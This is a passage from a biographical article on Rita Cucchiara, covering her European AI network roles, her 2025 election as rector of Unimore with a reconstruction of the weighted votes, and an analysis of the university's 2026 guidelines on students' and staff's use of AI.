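Cucchiara, who was already a fellow of the network, has directed its Modena unit since 2020. In 2021 the unit was one of three in Italy, along with those in Genoa and Turin. Its members come from Unimore, the University of Florence and CINECA, the university consortium that runs Italy's largest supercomputers.

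Cucchiara joined the board of directors of the ELLIS network in 2020. In 2023 and 2024 she represented ELLIS in ADRA, an association of researchers and companies that advises the European Commission on what Horizon Europe should fund in AI, data and robotics.

She has led Unimore's part in three Horizon Europe projects with close ties to ELLIS. ELSA, which began in 2022, aims to make AI systems safe and secure against attack. ELIAS (2023–26) studies sustainable AI, including its effects on individuals and society. ELLIOT (2025–28) develops large open models that handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. The opening of the UniMORE AI Center included an ELLIOT workshop, according to AImageLab.

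#### IT4LIA

Since 2025 Cucchiara has also been Unimore's contact for IT4LIA, an EU "AI factory" coordinated by CINECA. AI factories combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical help for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Europe had seven of them according to her CV of March 2025, and EuroHPC had raised the number to 19 by October 2025.

The centre is in Bologna, about 40 kilometres from Modena. The ministry's experts had suggested this site in 2019 because CINECA and the INFN were both moving their computers there. They estimated Italy's total computing capacity at 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations a second) and thought €35 million would double it. By the time of IT4LIA, governments were paying hundreds of millions for a single AI machine.

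### Research boards

Cucchiara joined the board of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in 2017. IIT is a foundation that employs its own scientists in fields such as robotics and new materials, and the board oversees its management and budget. According to her CV, she also coordinated an evaluation panel there from 2021 to 2024 and sat on the council for the institute's 2024–29 strategic plan.

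Cucchiara joined the board of the FAIR Foundation in 2022. FAIR is the hub of a national partnership on AI, and EU recovery funds pay for it until 2026. It also funded her research. Her October 2023 CV at the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri lists her as coordinator of a FAIR project on models that combine images and language, and she had a second affiliation, with the CNR institute in Pisa, because of her FAIR research.

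Cucchiara helped draft the programme that called for a hub and spokes, then sat on the hub's board and led one of the projects it funded. Such overlaps are common in a national field of this size, and there is no sign that she broke any rule, but a board works best when some of its members have no project of their own at stake.

### Running conferences

Computer vision researchers, unlike those in most sciences, publish their best work at conferences instead of in journals. *AI for Future Italy* includes a request that the state count papers from leading conferences when it evaluates Italian universities.

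At a conference, each area chair oversees a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. Programme chairs appoint the area chairs, manage the reviewing and make the final selection. General chairs are responsible for the whole event, including the venue, budget, sponsors and choice of programme chairs. There are usually several general chairs, and they don't decide on individual papers.

Cucchiara was an area chair at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, every year from 2018 to 2021, and a programme chair at ICCV in Venice. She was also a general chair of ECCV 2022 in Tel Aviv, the main European computer vision conference, and of CVPR 2024 in Seattle, the largest in the world, which received more than 11,000 papers. The speaker biography that misdates her CVPL presidency also lists CVPR 2024 among her programme chair posts, but both of her detailed CVs list her as general chair.

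## Rector of the university and her views on AI

### The 2025 election

Cucchiara came second in the first round of Unimore's election for rector on 4 June 2025, with 375.3 votes to Tommaso Fabbri's 379.6, according to Unimore's *Elezione del Rettore dell'Università degli Studi di Modena e Reggio Emilia* (2025). Alessandro Capra had 185.6 and Giovanna Galli 170.6. She beat Fabbri in the run-off on 16 June by 565.3 votes to 547.8, according to Unimore's *Elezione del Rettore dell'Università degli Studi di Modena e Reggio Emilia 2025-2031* (2025). Wikipedia's date for the election, 27 June, is wrong.

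The totals contain fractions because ballots carry different weights. In the run-off, 850 academics and researchers, 599 technical and administrative staff and 148 student representatives voted, according to Unimore. The official count lists only weighted totals, but the weights follow from the arithmetic. Suppose that academics and student representatives (998 people) had one full vote each, and staff a smaller one, *w*. All the votes, including blank ones, add up to 1,132.8349, so 998 + 599*w* = 1,132.8349 and *w* is exactly 0.2251. With that weight, only one set of whole ballots produces the published results:

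| Run-off | Academics and student representatives (weight 1) | Staff (weight 0.2251) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucchiara | 484 | 361 | 565.2611 |
| Fabbri | 501 | 208 | 547.8208 |
| Blank | 13 | 30 | 19.7530 |

This is a reconstruction, but a wrong assumption about the weights would be unlikely to give whole numbers in every row. Together the staff had the weight of about 135 academics, or 15% of the 899 entitled to vote, and the rules probably set that percentage.

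Fabbri therefore led by 17 votes among academics and student representatives combined. Cucchiara won because staff preferred her by 153 ballots, worth 34.4 weighted votes. She told Reggionline that voters at the university's Reggio Emilia sites had been decisive, but the official count doesn't separate Modena's votes from Reggio Emilia's. Both explanations could be right, since her margin was 17.4 votes and almost any group of supporters was therefore decisive.

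Cucchiara's term as rector runs from 2025 to 2031. The official title is *Magnifico Rettore*, but Cucchiara, the first woman in the post, told Reggionline that she calls herself *rettrice*, the feminine form. She said her priorities were to make the university more international, reorganise its governance and strengthen teaching, and she promised that Reggio would matter more.

Unimore (2025) reported that at the handover on 31 October 2025 she added to her aims guidance and mentoring for students, closer work with the two cities and their businesses, and a "digitally minded organisation". These aims are broad and have no targets or dates, so it will be hard to judge in 2031 whether she has met them.

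Cucchiara appointed Costantino Grana, one of her earliest research partners in Modena, vice-rector for digital transformation and AI. She made Mirco Marchetti delegate for cybersecurity and cloud infrastructure, a post below vice-rector. Both come from her engineering department, which supplied three vice-rectors and nine delegates or subject leads, according to Unimore's *Governance di Ateneo 2025*.

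### The AI guidelines of July 2026

Unimore's rules on AI date from 29 July 2026, almost nine months into her term. At about the same time, the university handed out more than 30,000 licences for Google's Gemini Edu and NotebookLM, and it planned courses in AI literacy from September, according to Sky TG24's *Modena, via libera dell’Ai per scrivere tesi di laurea* (2026). Gemini Edu is a chatbot for education, and NotebookLM answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Some people at Unimore probably had both tools before the rules existed, because the university's instructions for using them date from March.

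Unimore's *Linee guida dell’Università degli studi di Modena e Reggio Emilia* (2026) binds students, doctoral candidates, teachers, researchers, administrative staff and registered outside collaborators. It also binds graduates for three years if they still use the university's computer services. Breaking the rules can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

A technical committee on AI sets the university's direction on AI and updates the list of authorised tools. The officer for digital transition puts the guidelines into practice, the data protection officer oversees the protection of personal data, and heads of department are responsible for compliance in their departments. The guidelines include a commitment to periodic revision but no date for it.

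#### Declaring use and making decisions

In general, people must declare AI use when it substantially affects the content or result of their work. Students must state in their work whether they used AI, how much and for what, with no exception for minor use. A student apparently has to declare even having a chatbot fix a few commas in a thesis, although a member of staff would not have to declare this in a report. Researchers must always mention AI use in the methods or notes of a publication, and may never list an AI system as an author or inventor.

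The guidelines also prohibit leaving high-impact decisions to AI. Their examples include recruiting and evaluating staff, selecting researchers and doctoral students, and imposing penalties. The university can adopt a system that helps to select staff, assess students or monitor them during exams, but only after an impact assessment, approval by its governing bodies and a guarantee of constant human oversight. Professors cannot introduce such a system on their own.

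A few uses are banned regardless of oversight, including social scoring and systems that recognise the emotions of students or staff, except for medical or safety purposes. Both bans follow the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk.

#### Confidential data

Most of the data rules depend on whether the university has authorised the tool. Nobody may enter personal data, unpublished research, internal documents or unfiled patents into an unauthorised system, because the provider might use them to train its models. The contracts for authorised tools rule this out. Unimore's *Breve guida all’utilizzo dell’App Gemini Edu* (2026) tells users to look for a padlock beside the prompt, which means Google won't train on the chat.

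Under the rules, information covered by a confidentiality agreement must not be entered into any AI system, even an authorised one. The same applies to manuscripts, projects and student work received for review or marking, unless the person or body that supplied them expressly agrees.

#### Permitted uses

An annex allows people to use AI, always with human review, to draft texts from public sources, translate and polish public texts, analyse public data, write code and prepare teaching material. They may not publish unchecked AI output or run untested AI code on the university's systems. Examiners may not let AI replace their judgement when marking exams and theses or awarding scholarships.

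Students may not use generative AI in exams, mid-term tests or the writing of a thesis unless the teacher or the responsible committee has explicitly agreed beforehand. Students with disabilities or learning disorders can still use aids already authorised for them. This rule, in the section for students, overrides the annex, which on its own would let a student draft a thesis with AI. The phrase "via libera" ("green light") in Sky TG24's headline is therefore misleading, although the article mentions the condition.

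#### A thesis under the rules

Suppose a master's student is writing a thesis on how a local factory finds defects in its products, and begins by uploading published papers to NotebookLM. According to Unimore's *Breve guida all’utilizzo dell’App Notebook lm Edu* (2026), the program can summarise the papers, draw mind maps and suggest questions. The student seems to need no permission for this, because the guidelines encourage students to use AI to clarify concepts and test themselves.

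The student has to ask the supervisor before using Gemini for the writing. The rules don't require a written answer, but an email would protect both of them. If the supervisor allows language correction and help with code, the student can have Gemini correct a chapter, but not write the literature review. The student must also test the code and remains responsible for any mistake Gemini introduces.

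The factory's data are harder to handle. If they are under a confidentiality agreement, the student can't put them into Gemini Edu, even with the supervisor's permission. Interviews with workers contain personal data, which may go into an authorised tool only if there is a legal basis, for an institutional purpose and as far as strictly necessary. Changing a worker's name to "Subject A" isn't enough, since someone may still be able to identify the worker.

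In the finished thesis, the student describes what AI did, for example that Gemini corrected the English in two chapters and wrote the scripts for the graphs. The supervisor may not paste the draft into a chatbot for comments without the student's consent. If the student conceals using AI, the university can treat this as a false account of the student's own contribution and open disciplinary proceedings.

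The boundary between studying and writing remains unclear. Asking Gemini to suggest a chapter order, for example, is brainstorming, which the guidelines encourage, but it is also part of writing a thesis. A few worked examples would help. *Linee guida sull’utilizzo dell’Intelligenza Artificiale nella didattica e nella ricerca* (2026), from the nearby graduate school IUSS Pavia, includes examples of use and sample declarations.

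### How she defended the guidelines

Cucchiara defended the guidelines in newspaper interviews in August 2026. Zazoom's *La rettrice Rita Cucchiara* (2026) reproduces part of the one that *il Resto del Carlino* published on 22 August. She said the university adopted them because the European Commission had asked for such measures and many Italian universities had already done the same. Asked about theses and exams, she answered, accurately, that the guidelines "do not liberalise" AI but allow it when the teacher finds it appropriate and consents. According to the newspaper's summary, she also thinks the university should trust its students.

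Her first reason explains only part of the text. European law affects AI training, personal data and high-risk systems, but it lets universities decide whether students may write a thesis with a chatbot.

The headlines are bolder. *Il Resto del Carlino*'s headline describes AI as "statistical reconstruction" and not using it as "anachronistic". In the headline of an earlier interview, from 3 August, she calls a ban impossible and adds that using AI doesn't mean copying. Headlines shorten what people say, so these phrases are weaker evidence of her views than her answers. "Statistical reconstruction" fits the guidelines, which warn that AI systems work with probabilities and can produce false or biased output.

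A total ban would be hard to enforce. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Dal tutor didattico virtuale all'orientamento degli studenti internazionali* (2025) reports that 89% of Italian students use AI to study. But Unimore bans AI by default in exams and theses, so Cucchiara can hardly think every ban is impossible. A ban is easier to enforce in an exam room, where an invigilator can keep chatbots out, than on a thesis that a student spends six months writing unsupervised at home.

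### The case for restriction

The best argument for a stricter rule is that students write a thesis largely to learn how to build an argument from sources. Whether or not they are caught, those who leave that work to a chatbot may get a good text without learning to do it. The guidelines contain the same warning, that complete delegation can weaken critical analysis and independent problem-solving.

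In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found evidence for this concern among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The percentages don't carry over to university theses, which are very different from school mathematics, but the result supports Unimore's distinction between AI that helps students think and AI that does the work for them, and gives supervisors a reason to refuse permission for drafting.

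Leaving the decision to each teacher also has drawbacks. Two students on the same degree course can face opposite rules because their supervisors disagree. The duty to declare AI use mainly burdens honest students, since a careful cheat will declare nothing. The guidelines are meant to address this by requiring teachers to choose exams and criteria that show what the student has personally understood and contributed. For a thesis, this would mean questioning the student closely about it, which takes more time than running a detection program but, unlike the program, tests understanding.

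One argument for Cucchiara's approach is that a single rule would suit some subjects badly. A supervisor in translation studies may need to forbid a tool that a supervisor in software engineering wants students to master. Unimore also requires teachers to put their rules in the description of each course, so students know them in advance.

#### What other universities do

The title of Sartori (2025), *Banning, reasoning or waiting*, names three responses to generative AI among Italian universities. Sartori warns that differences in money and staff could widen inequality between universities. Unimore's response is mostly reasoning, although it bans AI in theses and exams by default. Its 30,000 licences illustrate the inequality Sartori warns about, because a poorer university may have to leave students to whatever tools they can afford.

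Several universities acted before Unimore. Insubria, in Lombardy, approved a "Non Decalogo" of nine general principles in May 2025 and left detailed rules for teaching and research until later, according to VareseNews' *L’Università dell’Insubria adotta il “Non Decalogo” per un uso etico dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025). Università di Pavia's *Linee Guida per l’utilizzo dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) followed a year later and presents AI as an opportunity to make education and research more competitive while protecting quality and fairness. Università di Catania's *Linee guida per l’utilizzo dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) followed in June 2026 and separates systems with a university licence from those without one, as Unimore does.

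The University of Padua has a separate text for teaching and for bachelor's, master's and doctoral theses, *Linee guida per l’impiego degli strumenti di IA generativa nella didattica*. It includes a section on AI detectors, which Unimore's rules don't cover.

Cucchiara's claim that Unimore was aligning itself with the best European universities is fair. Giordano and Lovergine (2025), in *L'Intelligenza artificiale generativa sta ridefinendo una nuova era per la ricerca accademica?*, examined the guidelines of 20 leading European universities and found that they encourage generative AI in research if its use is appropriate and transparent. This supports her comparison but doesn't show that the approach works, since the guidelines are policies and don't measure what students learn. Unimore was also not early for a university with so much expertise in AI.

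### Her statements on AI

Cucchiara's book for general readers, *L'intelligenza non è artificiale* ("Intelligence is not artificial"), came out in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what she thinks of the chatbots that her university now distributes.

At the Ital-IA conference in March 2019, Cucchiara said AI research was still in its early stages and expected a strong impact on transport and public administration, according to Blitz quotidiano. Her recent statements focus more on who makes the technology. At Forum PA, a public administration conference, in June 2026, she argued that Italy must produce AI as well as use it responsibly, according to Modena 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l'intelligenza artificiale dentro l'alleanza* (2026).

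According to AImageLab's *Rita Cucchiara's Interview on La Repubblica* (2026), Cucchiara told the newspaper in April that she wants Unimore to adapt open-source models to the needs of particular companies, from manufacturing to finance, rather than compete with OpenAI on large language models. She also warned that Europe would weaken its position by relying on outside technology, and called for investment in infrastructure, research and people.

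These two aims are in some tension. Adapting an open model is cheaper than training one, and its maker can't take back a copy that a university has already downloaded, but the university still depends on someone else to release the next one. Unimore also depends on American companies for hardware and everyday software. Its new AI centre in Modena works with Nvidia, and Reggionline reported that the university signed an agreement with AMD, another American chip company, just before the centre opened. Its students use Google's tools. These ties show how far Italy is from the autonomy she asks for, but they don't refute her argument, which is about Europe as a whole. One university could hardly avoid American suppliers.

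In the same interview she blamed low pay for the loss of Italian researchers, who often find much better offers abroad after their doctorates: "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries." A rector can do little about this alone, because national law sets the pay scales for professors.

In these statements, Cucchiara stressed the dangers of depending on foreign suppliers, losing skilled people and using AI carelessly. She wants students, professionals and public employees to be trained in AI, along with critical thinking, ethics and awareness of privacy. She did not raise the danger there that people might lose control of advanced AI.

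On the AI Act, her August interview shows only that she sees European requirements as a reason to act. We can't infer from this remark or from the guidelines whether she considers the law well designed, because universities have to comply with it whatever their rectors think.

### Her posts in December 2026

Cucchiara's detailed CV dates from March 2025, before the election, and some of its entries are out of date.

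| Post | Latest evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rector of Unimore | Term from 1 November 2025 to 2031 | Current |
| Head of AImageLab | Named as head and rector by AImageLab in April 2026 | Very probably current |
| Director of AIRI | Held it in June 2025; Simone Calderara was director by July 2026 | Ended |
| Director of the ELLIS unit in Modena | CV of March 2025 | Unconfirmed |
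| Board member, Prometeia | Unimore, June 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Advisory boards of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona | Unimore, June 2025 | Unconfirmed |

Unimore's announcement of her election also describes her as coordinator of AIIS "since 2018", although she had left that post in 2021.
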